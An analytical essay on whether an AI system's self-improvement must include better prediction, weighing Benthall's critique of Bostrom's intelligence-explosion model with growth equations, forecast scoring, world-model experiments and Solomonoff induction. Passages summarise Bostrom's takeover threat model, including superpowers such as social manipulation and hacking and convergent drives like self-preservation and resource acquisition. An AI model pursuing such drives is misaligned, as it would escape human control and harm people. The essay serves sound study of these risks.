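# Prediction as a Part of Intelligence, and Whether Self-Improvement Must Include Better Forecasting

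## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI system improves itself when it raises its own ability, whether by rewriting its code, changing its training, adopting a new method or building a successor. A more able system should also be better at improving itself, and some writers expect this feedback to produce an intelligence explosion, in which the growth of the system's intelligence accelerates rapidly. How far such growth could go depends on which abilities the system would have to improve along the way. These may include prediction, in the broad sense of assigning probabilities to things not yet observed, including the results of an action not yet taken.

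Suppose a program that plans routes for delivery vans rewrites part of its own code, and the vans then finish their rounds ten minutes earlier. The program has become better at routing, but it may not have become better at predicting traffic. The new code might estimate the chance of a jam more accurately, or it might use the same traffic estimates but compare a million routes in the time it used to take to compare a thousand.

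Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, conjectured that part of what it means for a system to become more intelligent in a domain is for it to "improve its ability to make predictions in that domain". This conjecture, called the prediction claim here, is the ninth proposition in his reconstruction of an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Benthall concluded from it that if prediction is very hard to improve from within, there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion.

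### Two readings of the claim

In the step version of the prediction claim, every gain in intelligence includes a gain in prediction. In the level version, high ability requires accurate prediction, though some gains along the way may come from elsewhere. One gain in intelligence without a gain in prediction would refute the step version. Refuting the level version is much harder, because it takes a highly capable system that predicts badly in the domain where it excels.

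The two versions of the claim lead to different conclusions about explosions. If the step version is true, a system that cannot improve its predictions at all by its own efforts cannot make itself any more intelligent. If only the level version is true, such a system can keep improving until its predictions are too poor to support a higher level of intelligence. How far it can go depends on how good its predictions were to begin with.

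Benthall's phrase "part of what it means" suits the step version better, but a remark in his paper complicates that version. He counts faster computation among the ways to become a better predictor, and adds that speed might improve independently of accuracy. If speed counts, the van program's faster search makes it a better predictor, but so does almost any gain in efficiency, and the claim is very easy to satisfy. If only accuracy counts, a van program with a faster search and unchanged traffic estimates is a counterexample. Accuracy is the more informative standard, and the usual scores for prediction measure it.

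### Three things to predict

Discussions of prediction and intelligence often fail to distinguish three things that can be predicted. The first is the next observation, which for the van program is the next reading from a traffic sensor. The second is the effect of one's own action, such as how long a van would take if the program sent it over the bridge. The third is distant events in the world, such as whether the city will close that bridge next year. Forecasting, the skill of giving probabilities for stated future events like elections or prices, concerns the third.

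The gap between the next observation and the effect of an action is easy to miss. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, write it as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t) \quad \text{and} \quad P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:t+H-1})).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $o$ is the observations over the next $H$ steps, and $a$ is the actions. The expression on the left gives the likely future if everyone keeps acting as they did in the data. The $do$ on the right means that someone sets the actions from outside. Suppose the company's records come from a time when drivers took the bridge only if an accident had blocked the ring road. In those records, vans on the bridge are nearly always late, because the whole city was jammed on those days. A model that fits the records perfectly will predict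 that any van on the bridge will be late, and this will be wrong if the program sends a van that way on a quiet Tuesday.

Language models have a version of the same gap. In their basic training they learn to continue text, and *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in that training directly teaches them what will follow from an action. Video generators have the gap too. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them as world models, meaning estimates of how likely each next state of an environment is given the present state and an action. It found that realistic pictures did not guarantee success at the task, and that how faithfully the video followed the intended action mattered more.

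Skill at predicting the near future does not automatically carry over to the far future either. When a model must build on its own earlier predictions, errors in those predictions carry into later ones. Yu and colleagues note that many world models that look strong when they start from the true history degrade sharply when they must rely on their own predictions. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets twenty steps in a row right only about 36% of the time.

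A system can also predict well without using its predictions for anything. The survey *Agentic World Modeling (2026)* gives the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate how the atmosphere evolves with no planner attached. So a claim that a system "predicts better in that domain" needs to specify which of the three targets is meant.

### How to score a prediction

A probability is rarely right or wrong on a single occasion, so researchers score many of them together. The standard method comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

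$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability stated for question $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$. If the event does not happen, the score is $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice as large.)

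The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. With a true chance of 70%, an honest 70% scores 0.21 on average and a bold 100% scores 0.30. Brier wanted exactly this: a score that gives the forecaster no reason to state anything other than what he believes.

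Calibration is a narrower quality. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. One series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's early data was poorly calibrated, because rain followed only about half of the forecasts that put its chance at 80% or more. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell one occasion from another. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored better, about 0.095, because they gave high probabilities when it rained and low ones when it did not.

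Many studies of AI agents use a cruder measure, the share of predictions that were correct. A confident error lowers this score by the same amount as a hesitant one.

### Why prediction is useful for almost any goal

Choosing between actions means comparing their expected results, which depend on probabilities. Suppose the bridge takes a van 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, while the ring road always takes 35. If the true chance of a jam is 30%, the bridge takes $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 60 = 32$ minutes on average, which is faster than the ring road. A program that puts the chance of a jam at 50% will expect the bridge to take 40 minutes, choose the ring road, and lose an average of three minutes a trip. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the vans carry or why. The instrumental case for prediction is that it helps with nearly every goal, because nearly every goal requires choosing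 between actions.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek better cognition, because better decisions serve most goals. He allows that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and that acquiring knowledge takes time and effort. He adds that, in the standard formal model, information that never affects a decision has no value.

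In the bridge example, the two routes are equally good when the chance of a jam is 37.5%, so a program that corrects its estimate from 35% to 30% predicts better but sends its vans the same way as before. Partly for this reason, a model's accuracy one step ahead is often a poor guide to how well an agent performs with it, according to the literature that Yu and colleagues review. A model can support good decisions even if it is accurate only where an error would change the choice.

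There is direct evidence that predicting before acting can help. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated building had to identify a partly hidden object and could move to get a better view. The agent proposed several plans, a world model generated what the agent would see under each, and the agent picked the most promising. A vision-language model alone identified 50.27% of the objects, in 6.24 steps on average. With the best commercial video generator as its world model, it identified 64.79%, in 4.06 steps on average. How general this benefit is remains open. The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots? (2026)* argues that the proper test compares, for each capability, an agent that predicts and then plans with a matched agent that maps observations directly to actions. It finds no type of current benchmark that does this.

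The claim that prediction is useful is weaker than the claim that it is part of every improvement, and an experiment by Che and colleagues distinguishes the two. They further trained a small language model, with seven billion parameters, in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The model was given the history and an action, predicted the next observation, and received a reward based on how well its prediction matched a target. For one copy of the model, the target was the game's actual next observation. For another, it was a real observation from a different moment in the game, so this copy learned to predict the wrong thing. Another copy received its rewards by coin flip. The results below are for the version of the game that lists the permitted actions.

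| Training | Single attempts that succeeded | Correct predictions | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48% | 45.75% | 24.69% |
| True observations | 37.30% | 57.00% | 3.26% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.55% | 27.25% | 2.13% |
| Coin-flip reward | 30.41% | 52.75% | 1.92% |

Training on mismatched observations tripled the success rate while accuracy fell by two fifths. All the trained copies compared more alternative actions before choosing and got stuck in loops less often, which seems to account for much of the gain. The copy trained on true observations did slightly better in the table, but when the researchers removed the list of permitted actions, the copy trained on mismatched observations did better (14.52% against 8.95%).

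This is some evidence against the step version, at least where the target is the effect of one's own action, but it does not clearly refute it. The test covers only the predictions that the model states, and a model rewarded for stating wrong outcomes may still act on better information than it states. In one episode, the model reasoned that heating an apple in the microwave would not work, then did so anyway and completed the chore. The researchers also did the training, so this was not self-improvement. Nor is this evidence against the level version, because an agent that fails two attempts in three has not reached a high level of ability.

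An agent that changes its behaviour also changes what it has to predict, because it ends up in different situations. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next (2026)* reports on agents in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks. One world model kept learning as its agent trained, and it predicted 84–86% of observations exactly throughout. Another started from the same point but stayed fixed, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. An agent may therefore have to keep learning about the world just to predict as well as it did before, so its accuracy can stay flat even when it has learned a good deal.

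### Bostrom's model of growth

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". To discuss how fast a machine might get there, he proposes that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

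$I$ is intelligence and $t$ is time. Optimization power, $O$, is the effort applied to making the system more intelligent, whoever applies it. Recalcitrance, $R$, is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the equation as "true by definition". The equation can't be used to forecast anything until someone specifies how $O$ and $R$ behave.

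If both stay constant, intelligence grows by the same amount every month. The explosion comes from letting the system contribute to its own improvement. In the simplest case $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the work of outside researchers and $\alpha I$ is the system's own work, which increases with its intelligence. With recalcitrance fixed at $k$,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k},$$

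and intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom calls the point at which the system's own contribution becomes the main one the crossover. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around human level, partly because a machine could quickly read what people have already written and run on more hardware, and he concluded that the passage from human level to superintelligence would more likely take minutes to years than decades. The guide's author was not persuaded, and singled out as most controversial the step from a high ratio of $O$ to $R$ to explosive growth.

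The equation has no term for prediction. If the prediction claim is right, and becoming more intelligent in a domain includes predicting better there, then the difficulty of improving one's predictions is part of $R$. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant domain is the improvement of intelligence itself, where the most obviously relevant predictions are about what a change to the system's own code or training would do. Benthall, however, discusses prediction in general, and his case rests on an argument that this part of $R$ is prohibitively high.

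## Benthall's argument that prediction limits self-improvement

Benthall split Bostrom's case for the danger of superintelligence into a chain of propositions. In this argument, almost any goal gives a system a reason to make itself more intelligent, and computers are easier to improve than brains. The improvement feeds on itself until the system is far enough ahead to dominate the world, probably in pursuit of goals that conflict with human values. Benthall disputed that improvement would feed on itself in this way. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that a large enough lead in intelligence would decide the fate of the world, and he left the proposition about conflicting goals to others.

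Benthall combines two arguments. The first uses a growth equation in which improvement gets harder as the system gets more intelligent, so growth never takes off. In the second, he analyzes prediction and concludes that every way of getting better at it either has a limit or depends on something outside the system. His claim about prediction connects the two arguments.

### From intelligence to prediction

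Benthall begins by narrowing the term "intelligence," which is too vague for anyone to say how hard it is to increase. An intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is good at improving intelligence, not one that outdoes humans at everything. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would speed up a takeoff: amplifying intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He also lists five things that agents with very different goals would seek: self-preservation, keeping their goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Benthall noticed that both lists include improving cognition and technology.

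He therefore proposed to ask how hard it would be to improve each of the tasks that make up this practical kind of intelligence. A task like prediction has a clear measure of success, and statisticians know a good deal about its limits, so the answers should be less speculative than answers about intelligence as a whole. He examined only prediction, which he chose because it helps with many other goals and is part of other abilities. For example, hackers and manipulators have to predict how a network or a person will react.

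Hacking also requires search, though. A hacker may know exactly how a program reacts to any input she tries and still have to find the one input among billions that lets her in. A faster search would make her more successful without making her predictions more accurate, as it did for the van program. Benthall does not ask how hard it would be to improve search or planning. His inference from the prediction claim assumes that one component that is hard to improve is enough to stop the whole system from improving, in which case he does not need to ask.

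### Growth when improvement gets harder

In Bostrom's simplest case recalcitrance stays constant while optimization power rises with intelligence, and growth is exponential. Benthall let recalcitrance rise too:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}.$$

The numerator is optimization power, as before. The denominator is recalcitrance, which starts at $\beta_r$ and rises by $\alpha_r$ with each point of intelligence. Benthall expects it to rise because some improvements take much longer to find than others, and a system will use up the easy ones first.

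Suppose optimization power is $I + 1$ and time is measured in months. The table gives the growth in intelligence per month, first with recalcitrance fixed at 10 and then with recalcitrance equal to $10 + 0.1I$.

| Intelligence | Growth, constant recalcitrance | Growth, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 100.1 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000.1 | 9.9 |

The last column never exceeds 10, however intelligent the system becomes, because in the long run each extra point of intelligence adds 1 to the top of the fraction and 0.1 to the bottom. Long-run growth is therefore linear. Benthall concludes that in this case there would be no intelligence explosion and much less risk of catastrophe.

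The two kinds of growth look much alike for quite a while, however. Starting from 10, a system with constant recalcitrance reaches 100 after 22 months, and a system with rising recalcitrance gets there after 31. The gap opens later. The first system reaches 1,000 after 45 months and 10,000 after 68, while the second takes 144 months and 1,066 months. Even so, the second system's linear growth can be very fast by human standards. If human level is 100, it passes that level within three years, adds the next 100 points in 17 months, and eventually adds 100 points every ten months.

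Much also depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises. If it is $10 + 0.001I$, the long-run limit on growth is 1,000 points a month, and getting from 10 to 1,000 takes 47 months, one month longer than with no rise. So the argument works only if improvement gets harder quickly, and at levels of intelligence that matter.

High recalcitrance also doesn't prevent exponential growth if it stays constant. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 in the first model stretches the doubling time from about seven months to about 58 years. That is too slow to be an explosion, but to rule one out this way, Benthall would have to say how high recalcitrance actually is, and the model has no units.

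Without units for $I$, even "linear" growth is hard to interpret. Suppose every ten points of intelligence doubled the number of useful drugs a system could design in a year. A steady gain of ten points a month would then double that number every month. The system's output would matter more to the people living alongside it than the shape of the curve for $I$.

Benthall also makes a small algebra mistake. He says that growth approaches its limit from below whenever all four parameters are positive, but a large outside research team can make it approach from above. With $\beta_o$ at 200 instead of 1, growth starts at about 19 points a month when intelligence is 10 and falls towards 10 points a month. Growth still ends up linear, as he concludes, but the system would progress fastest early on.

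Benthall put the paper online in 2017 and asked for comments on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, warning that his argument was more than a year old and might be dated. Most of the replies were critical, and one later commenter credited the main objections to two users, jimrandomh and dogiv. Responding to the growth model, one commenter wrote that Benthall's argument works only if the recalcitrance of prediction rises at least linearly with intelligence over the range of interest, and that he had given little support for that.

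"At least linearly" is the right condition for Benthall's own result, but a gentler rise would also end exponential growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets out a common way of modelling the possibilities, where $A$ is some measure of an AI system's ability:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

Growth is linear if $r = 0$ and exponential if $r = 1$. If $r$ is above 1, ability in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Benthall's rising recalcitrance lowers $r$ from 1 to 0 in the long run. If recalcitrance rises only as the square root of ability, $r$ is ½ and ability grows as the square of time, so growth still accelerates, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Whether this counts as an "intelligence explosion" depends partly on the definition and partly on how fast growth starts.

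The idea that improvements get harder to find has remained a standard reason for doubting an explosion, and the essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes it the central one. Economists build the idea into their models of research, where they call it fishing out: the first ideas are easy to catch, and later ones take more effort. Ord describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which

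$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour, $\delta$ is its productivity, $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ is the strength of fishing out. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive $\beta$ rules out exponential growth. But if AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and $A$ measures how efficiently those systems run, doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers. The exponent on $A$ then becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$. For illustration, if $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1 instead, the exponent is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential.

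This makes Benthall's equation somewhat less persuasive. Rising difficulty stops an explosion only if it outpaces the rise in research effort, and there is no general reason why it must. But Ord stresses that a model in which $A$ is efficiency describes an explosion in the quantity of research labour and leaves out any rise in intelligence. More copies of an equally good predictor would be enough to drive such an explosion, which counts against the view that rapid self-improvement always requires better prediction.

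### Four ways to predict better

So far nothing has tied the rise in recalcitrance to prediction. For that Benthall turns to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

$H$ is a hypothesis and $D$ is the data. $P(H)$, the prior, is how probable the hypothesis was before the data came in, and $P(H \mid D)$ is how probable it is afterwards. Suppose the van program starts with a 30% chance that the bridge has jammed, and then a sensor reports slow traffic. The sensor reports slow traffic on 90% of jammed days and on 20% of clear ones. The chance of a jam is now

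$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 66\%.$$

Benthall grants that statisticians might dispute whether this is the best description of prediction. He uses it to identify four ways a system might get closer to the truth, and asks what would stop each one.

| Factor | In the bridge example | Limit, according to Benthall | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of computation | Getting 66% from these figures | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
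| Speed | Getting it before the turn-off | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The initial 30% | The true prior | Infinite, since the system cannot alter it |
| Data | The sensor report | None | Unknown |

**Accuracy.** Improvement in accuracy has to stop once a system applies Bayes' rule perfectly. With one bridge and one sensor, the program reaches this limit immediately. But with fifty roads, each either clear or jammed, the city has $2^{50}$ possible states, about a thousand trillion. A program that checked a billion states per second would need 13 days for a single update. With sixty roads, it would need 36 years. Real systems have to approximate, and most are far from the limit.

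One of the LessWrong replies made a similar point. If reasoning were only the repeated use of Bayes' rule, the commenter wrote, people would differ in intelligence only through their processing speed and their access to data. Much of the skill lies in finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce. Suppose the fifty roads form a single line, and a jam on one road directly affects only the roads next to it. A program that uses this structure can get the exact answer with a few hundred multiplications, which cuts the time from 13 days to far less than a second with the same data, hardware and prior. Changing the algorithm is enough to make the prediction arrive in time to be useful, although Benthall writes that "purely algorithmic" self-improvement is particularly limited. Not every problem has a shortcut like this, and a system that had already found all the shortcuts would have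 little left to gain. Benthall offers no evidence that a system at human level would already have found them.

**Speed.** A system can test new algorithms and keep the faster ones until it is using its hardware as efficiently as possible. Benthall adds that a system able to obtain more hardware would not face this limit. Commenters again asked how far away the limit is. One observed that evolution produced the mathematician John von Neumann even though the human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb and has to fit through the birth canal, constraints that a data centre does not face.

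Benthall's argument about the prior is true by definition. In the Bayesian model, the prior is whatever the system believes before it learns anything, so the system cannot have learned it. Any change to the prior that didn't come from data would be a lucky guess. He therefore gives it infinite recalcitrance at every level, not just near a limit.

The starting prior, which Benthall treats as fixed, may matter very little. Suppose one program starts with an estimate that the bridge is jammed on 10% of days and another starts with 60%, and each gives its estimate about as much weight as ten days of observations. After both have recorded 300 days of traffic, 90 of them jammed, their estimates are 29% and 31%. The next morning, each will use its new estimate as the prior for interpreting the sensor. In this everyday sense, systems learn priors all the time, which is why the commenter who wrote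 about approximations objected to Benthall's phrase "accidentally gifted". The commenter considers learning good priors, whether from experience or through optimization "in a box", a critical part of becoming capable.

Benthall's argument holds up better when data are scarce. For example, nobody has 300 comparable cases from which to learn whether the city will close the bridge next year. Two forecasters who start with very different estimates may continue to disagree, and a system with a poor starting estimate has no quick way to discover that it is poor. A prior of zero is worse, because no amount of evidence will raise it.

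**Data.** Benthall finds no limit to the improvement in predictions that better data can bring. He points out that more data can also make a system's predictions worse if the sample is biased. The records of vans that used the bridge only after accidents are such a sample. His main argument is that collecting data requires interacting with the world, so a system cannot do it purely autonomously. The difficulty depends on the environment, and he lists the recalcitrance of data collection as unknown.

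Commenters doubted that data would run short. One argued that a system with internet access could process only a small fraction of what is there in any reasonable time, so it would have plenty to learn from without collecting anything new. In some domains a system can also make its own data, as game-playing programs do by playing against themselves. But the same commenter agreed that strictly limiting a system's access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. The internet is also more useful for some predictions than for others. A system trying to predict the effect of a particular change to its own training may find nothing written about it, and may have to run the experiment.

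The unknown in the last row weakens the whole analysis, because data is the only one of the four factors without a bound, and Benthall says that performance depends critically on it. He therefore concludes only that if a system faces rising costs as it searches for new data and hardware, recalcitrance will rise with intelligence, and an explosion may become very unlikely. He gives a plausible reason why costs might rise but doesn't estimate how fast they would.

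Benthall's conclusion also applies only to "autonomous" machines. A machine with fixed hardware and no new data would eventually run out of ways to predict better. A machine that can rent servers, read the web and run experiments is not autonomous in Benthall's strict sense, but it could still do nearly all the work of improving itself. Bostrom expected a system to gain from running on more hardware and reading what people have written, so an argument about a machine that can do neither doesn't refute him.

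### How far away the limits are

Benthall concludes that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are too high for an intelligence explosion. The bluntest LessWrong reply to his statement that he had found this began "No, you didn't". The commenter wrote that Benthall had shown that algorithmic improvement must stop somewhere, which most people already accept, and that this is a very different claim from saying the process will not happen. The important question is how much room for improvement there is just above human level.

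The difference shows up as soon as there are numbers in it. Suppose intelligence grows by 10% a month, slowing as it nears a ceiling of one million:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.1\,I\left(1 - \frac{I}{1{,}000{,}000}\right).$$

At a human level of 100, the ceiling lowers the growth rate by 0.01%. At 10,000, a hundred times the human level, it lowers the rate by 1%, and it halves the rate only at 500,000. Recalcitrance does go to infinity at the ceiling, as Benthall says it does for accuracy and speed, but the system first goes through what any observer would call an explosion. If the ceiling were 150 instead, the same equation would describe a machine that became slightly more intelligent than people and then stopped improving.

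Ord makes the same allowance for his own, more explosive models. He expects something to end such growth before it becomes infinite, and he compares the growth to the early part of an S-shaped curve. A model that holds only briefly can still cover an enormous range of ability if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

Some commenters partly agreed with Benthall. One thought that his summary overreached but that he had a good point about recalcitrance, since nobody can sensibly treat it as constant. This commenter wrote that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow S-shaped curves that look exponential at first, and that they differ in scale. Another thought that Benthall's conclusion might be roughly correct, but that he switched between saying that an explosion will eventually reach limits and saying that recalcitrance will be high at human level.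 On this reading, he and Bostrom disagree about how many easy improvements remain, which is an empirical question that Bayes' rule can't answer. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had written a paper arguing the opposite, granted that prediction has limits but doubted that they keep an AI anywhere near the human level.

Benthall claims less in parts of the paper than its title suggests. He says twice, after presenting the growth equation and again at the end, that he does not have a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion, although in the abstract he says he considers and rejects the possibility of the catastrophe. For this reason, one commenter called the subtitle, which presents the paper as a refutation of Bostrom, hyperbole. Benthall's practical advice fits the weaker claim better. He suggests that if data and hardware limit the growth of intelligence, regulators of computing hardware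 and data storage may matter more for the future of AI than algorithm designers. In his forum note, he described this shift of attention towards data collection and retention as the point of the article. The advice makes sense if someone has to keep data and hardware scarce, but such regulation would be unnecessary if prediction were prohibitively hard to improve anyway.

### A part or a bottleneck

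Suppose Benthall is right about prediction, and a system cannot improve its predictions at all by its own efforts. He infers from the prediction claim, without further argument, that there will be no autonomous explosion. But the claim is that better prediction is "part of" becoming more intelligent, and whether a fixed part limits the whole depends on how the parts combine.

Imagine that ability in some domain depends on only two things, prediction ($P$) and planning ($S$), both measured on the same scale. One possibility is that ability is the smaller of the two:

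$$A = \min(P, S).$$

With prediction fixed at 4, raising planning from 4 to 400 achieves nothing, and ability stays at 4. Prediction is a bottleneck. A navigator who has no idea where the rocks are gets no benefit from a better method of plotting courses between them. Another possibility is that ability is the square root of the product:

$$A = \sqrt{PS}.$$

The same rise in planning now takes ability from 4 to 40. Prediction is still part of ability, and improving it would help, but a system that doesn't get better at predicting can make up for that by planning better.

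A part can slow growth without being a bottleneck, so this does not by itself refute Benthall's inference. Suppose the system starts with 4 in both prediction and planning, and raises each part it can improve at a rate of a tenth of the system's current ability per month. If it can raise both, its ability increases tenfold in 23 months under any of these formulas. The next table shows what happens if prediction stays at 4 and only planning improves.

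| How ability depends on prediction and planning | Months to increase ability tenfold |
|---|---|
| Mostly planning: $A = P^{0.1}S^{0.9}$ | 29 |
| Both equally: $A = \sqrt{PS}$ | 180 |
| The smaller of the two: $A = \min(P, S)$ | Never |

In the middle row, ability grows by a steady 0.2 points a month. A fixed ability to predict has turned exponential growth into linear growth, as Benthall argued, but it does not limit how able the system can become. In the top row, growth is no longer exponential either, but it keeps accelerating, and the tenfold gain arrives only six months late. So even if prediction cannot improve from within, the consequences could range from a short delay to a complete stop, depending on how much prediction contributes to improving AI systems and how easily other abilities can substitute for it.

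The same uncertainty affects arguments on the other side. One commenter on LessWrong listed about thirty ways an AI system could improve itself, from better hardware to making copies. He reasoned that even if each levelled off after a fivefold gain, the total improvement would be astronomically large. The total would be nearly $10^{21}$ if every gain multiplied all the others, but only fivefold if the scarcest component set the level of ability.

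Bottlenecks don't support the step version of the prediction claim, on which every gain in intelligence includes a gain in prediction. The formula most favorable to Benthall's argument sets ability equal to the smaller of prediction and planning. If prediction starts at 4 and planning at 2, raising planning to 4 doubles the system's ability without improving its predictions. Prediction becomes the bottleneck only after planning has caught up with it, which fits the level version of the claim.

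Benthall's conclusion therefore needs a stronger premise than the one he states. The step version would be strong enough, but it is much less plausible than the remark that prediction is part of intelligence. The van program with the faster search is a counterexample to the step version, and the household-chores experiment by Che and colleagues is also some evidence against it.

Benthall himself describes a kind of self-improvement that requires little prediction. When he discusses speed, he notes that a system could experiment with new algorithms and select the ones that perform better on benchmark tests. Such a system doesn't have to foresee which algorithm will do best. It does have to assume that the tests fairly represent its future work, which is a kind of prediction, but one that need not improve with every round. Poor foresight slows the system down. If one proposed change in a hundred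 is an improvement, it needs about a hundred trials to find one, whereas a system with enough foresight to be right half the time needs about two. A hundred trials take under two hours if each lasts a minute, but more than eight years if each is a month-long training run.

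## Two ideal predictors, AIXI and Deutsch's oracle

Benthall asked how hard it would be for a system to predict better. We can instead suppose that a system already predicts about as well as anything could, and ask what else it would need. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has described AIXI, a mathematical agent that combines a universal predictor with a rule for choosing actions. The physicist David Deutsch has imagined an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment and does nothing else. Nobody could build either, but both make it easy to distinguish prediction from the rest of intelligence.

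### Solomonoff's predictor

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. The method formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simpler rules, which people also apply in intelligence tests. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

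Solomonoff treated every computer program that outputs a string of bits as a hypothesis about the data. A program $\ell$ bits long has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $x*$ is any output that begins with $x$. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far. It then compares the weight of the programs that continue with 0 to that of the programs that continue with 1.

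This predictor makes few mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the true sequence. That program always fits the data, so the total weight of the programs that fit never falls below $2^{-100}$. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, that total at least halves. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs.

A similar result holds when chance affects the sequence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's bound, which holds up to an additive constant:

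$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu).$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the true probability that the next bit is 0, and $\xi_t$ is the probability the predictor gives it. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true probabilities, is the length of the shortest program that computes them. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 35 over the infinite future. The same squared errors raise a forecaster's expected Brier score above the unavoidable minimum.

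Benthall's worry that a system cannot improve its own prior matters less here, because Solomonoff's prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight. If the true hypothesis starts with a low weight, the predictor makes a limited amount of extra error but can still learn it. However, no computer can calculate $\xi$, because there is no general way to find out which programs will ever produce the required output.

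### Why a powerful predictor is complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a simple program that a computer can run might do nearly as well. He counted a predictor as able to learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

For any such predictor, someone can write a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor is wrong at every step. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least roughly $n$. (This limit doesn't apply to Solomonoff's method, because no program can run it.) Simple predictors can still learn some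 very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever.

Legg's theorem limits what a program can achieve by working on itself in isolation. Suppose a program repeatedly rewrites itself with no data or random numbers from outside. The original program and the number one million are enough to reconstruct the millionth version, so that version is barely more complex than the original. By the theorem, it therefore cannot learn every sequence up to a complexity much higher than the original program's. In this narrow sense, Benthall is right that an autonomous system cannot keep improving its predictions.

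But only strange sequences require a complex predictor. Legg also proved that a single simple program can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, once $n$ is large enough. At the 300th bit, that limit is about $10^{90}$ steps, which should cover anything a real system will have to predict. The simple program is far too slow to use, however. With 50 bits of data, it runs about $2^{51}$ programs for $2^{51}$ steps each, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps in all. The obstacle for these sequences is computing time, which a system can reduce by finding better algorithms.

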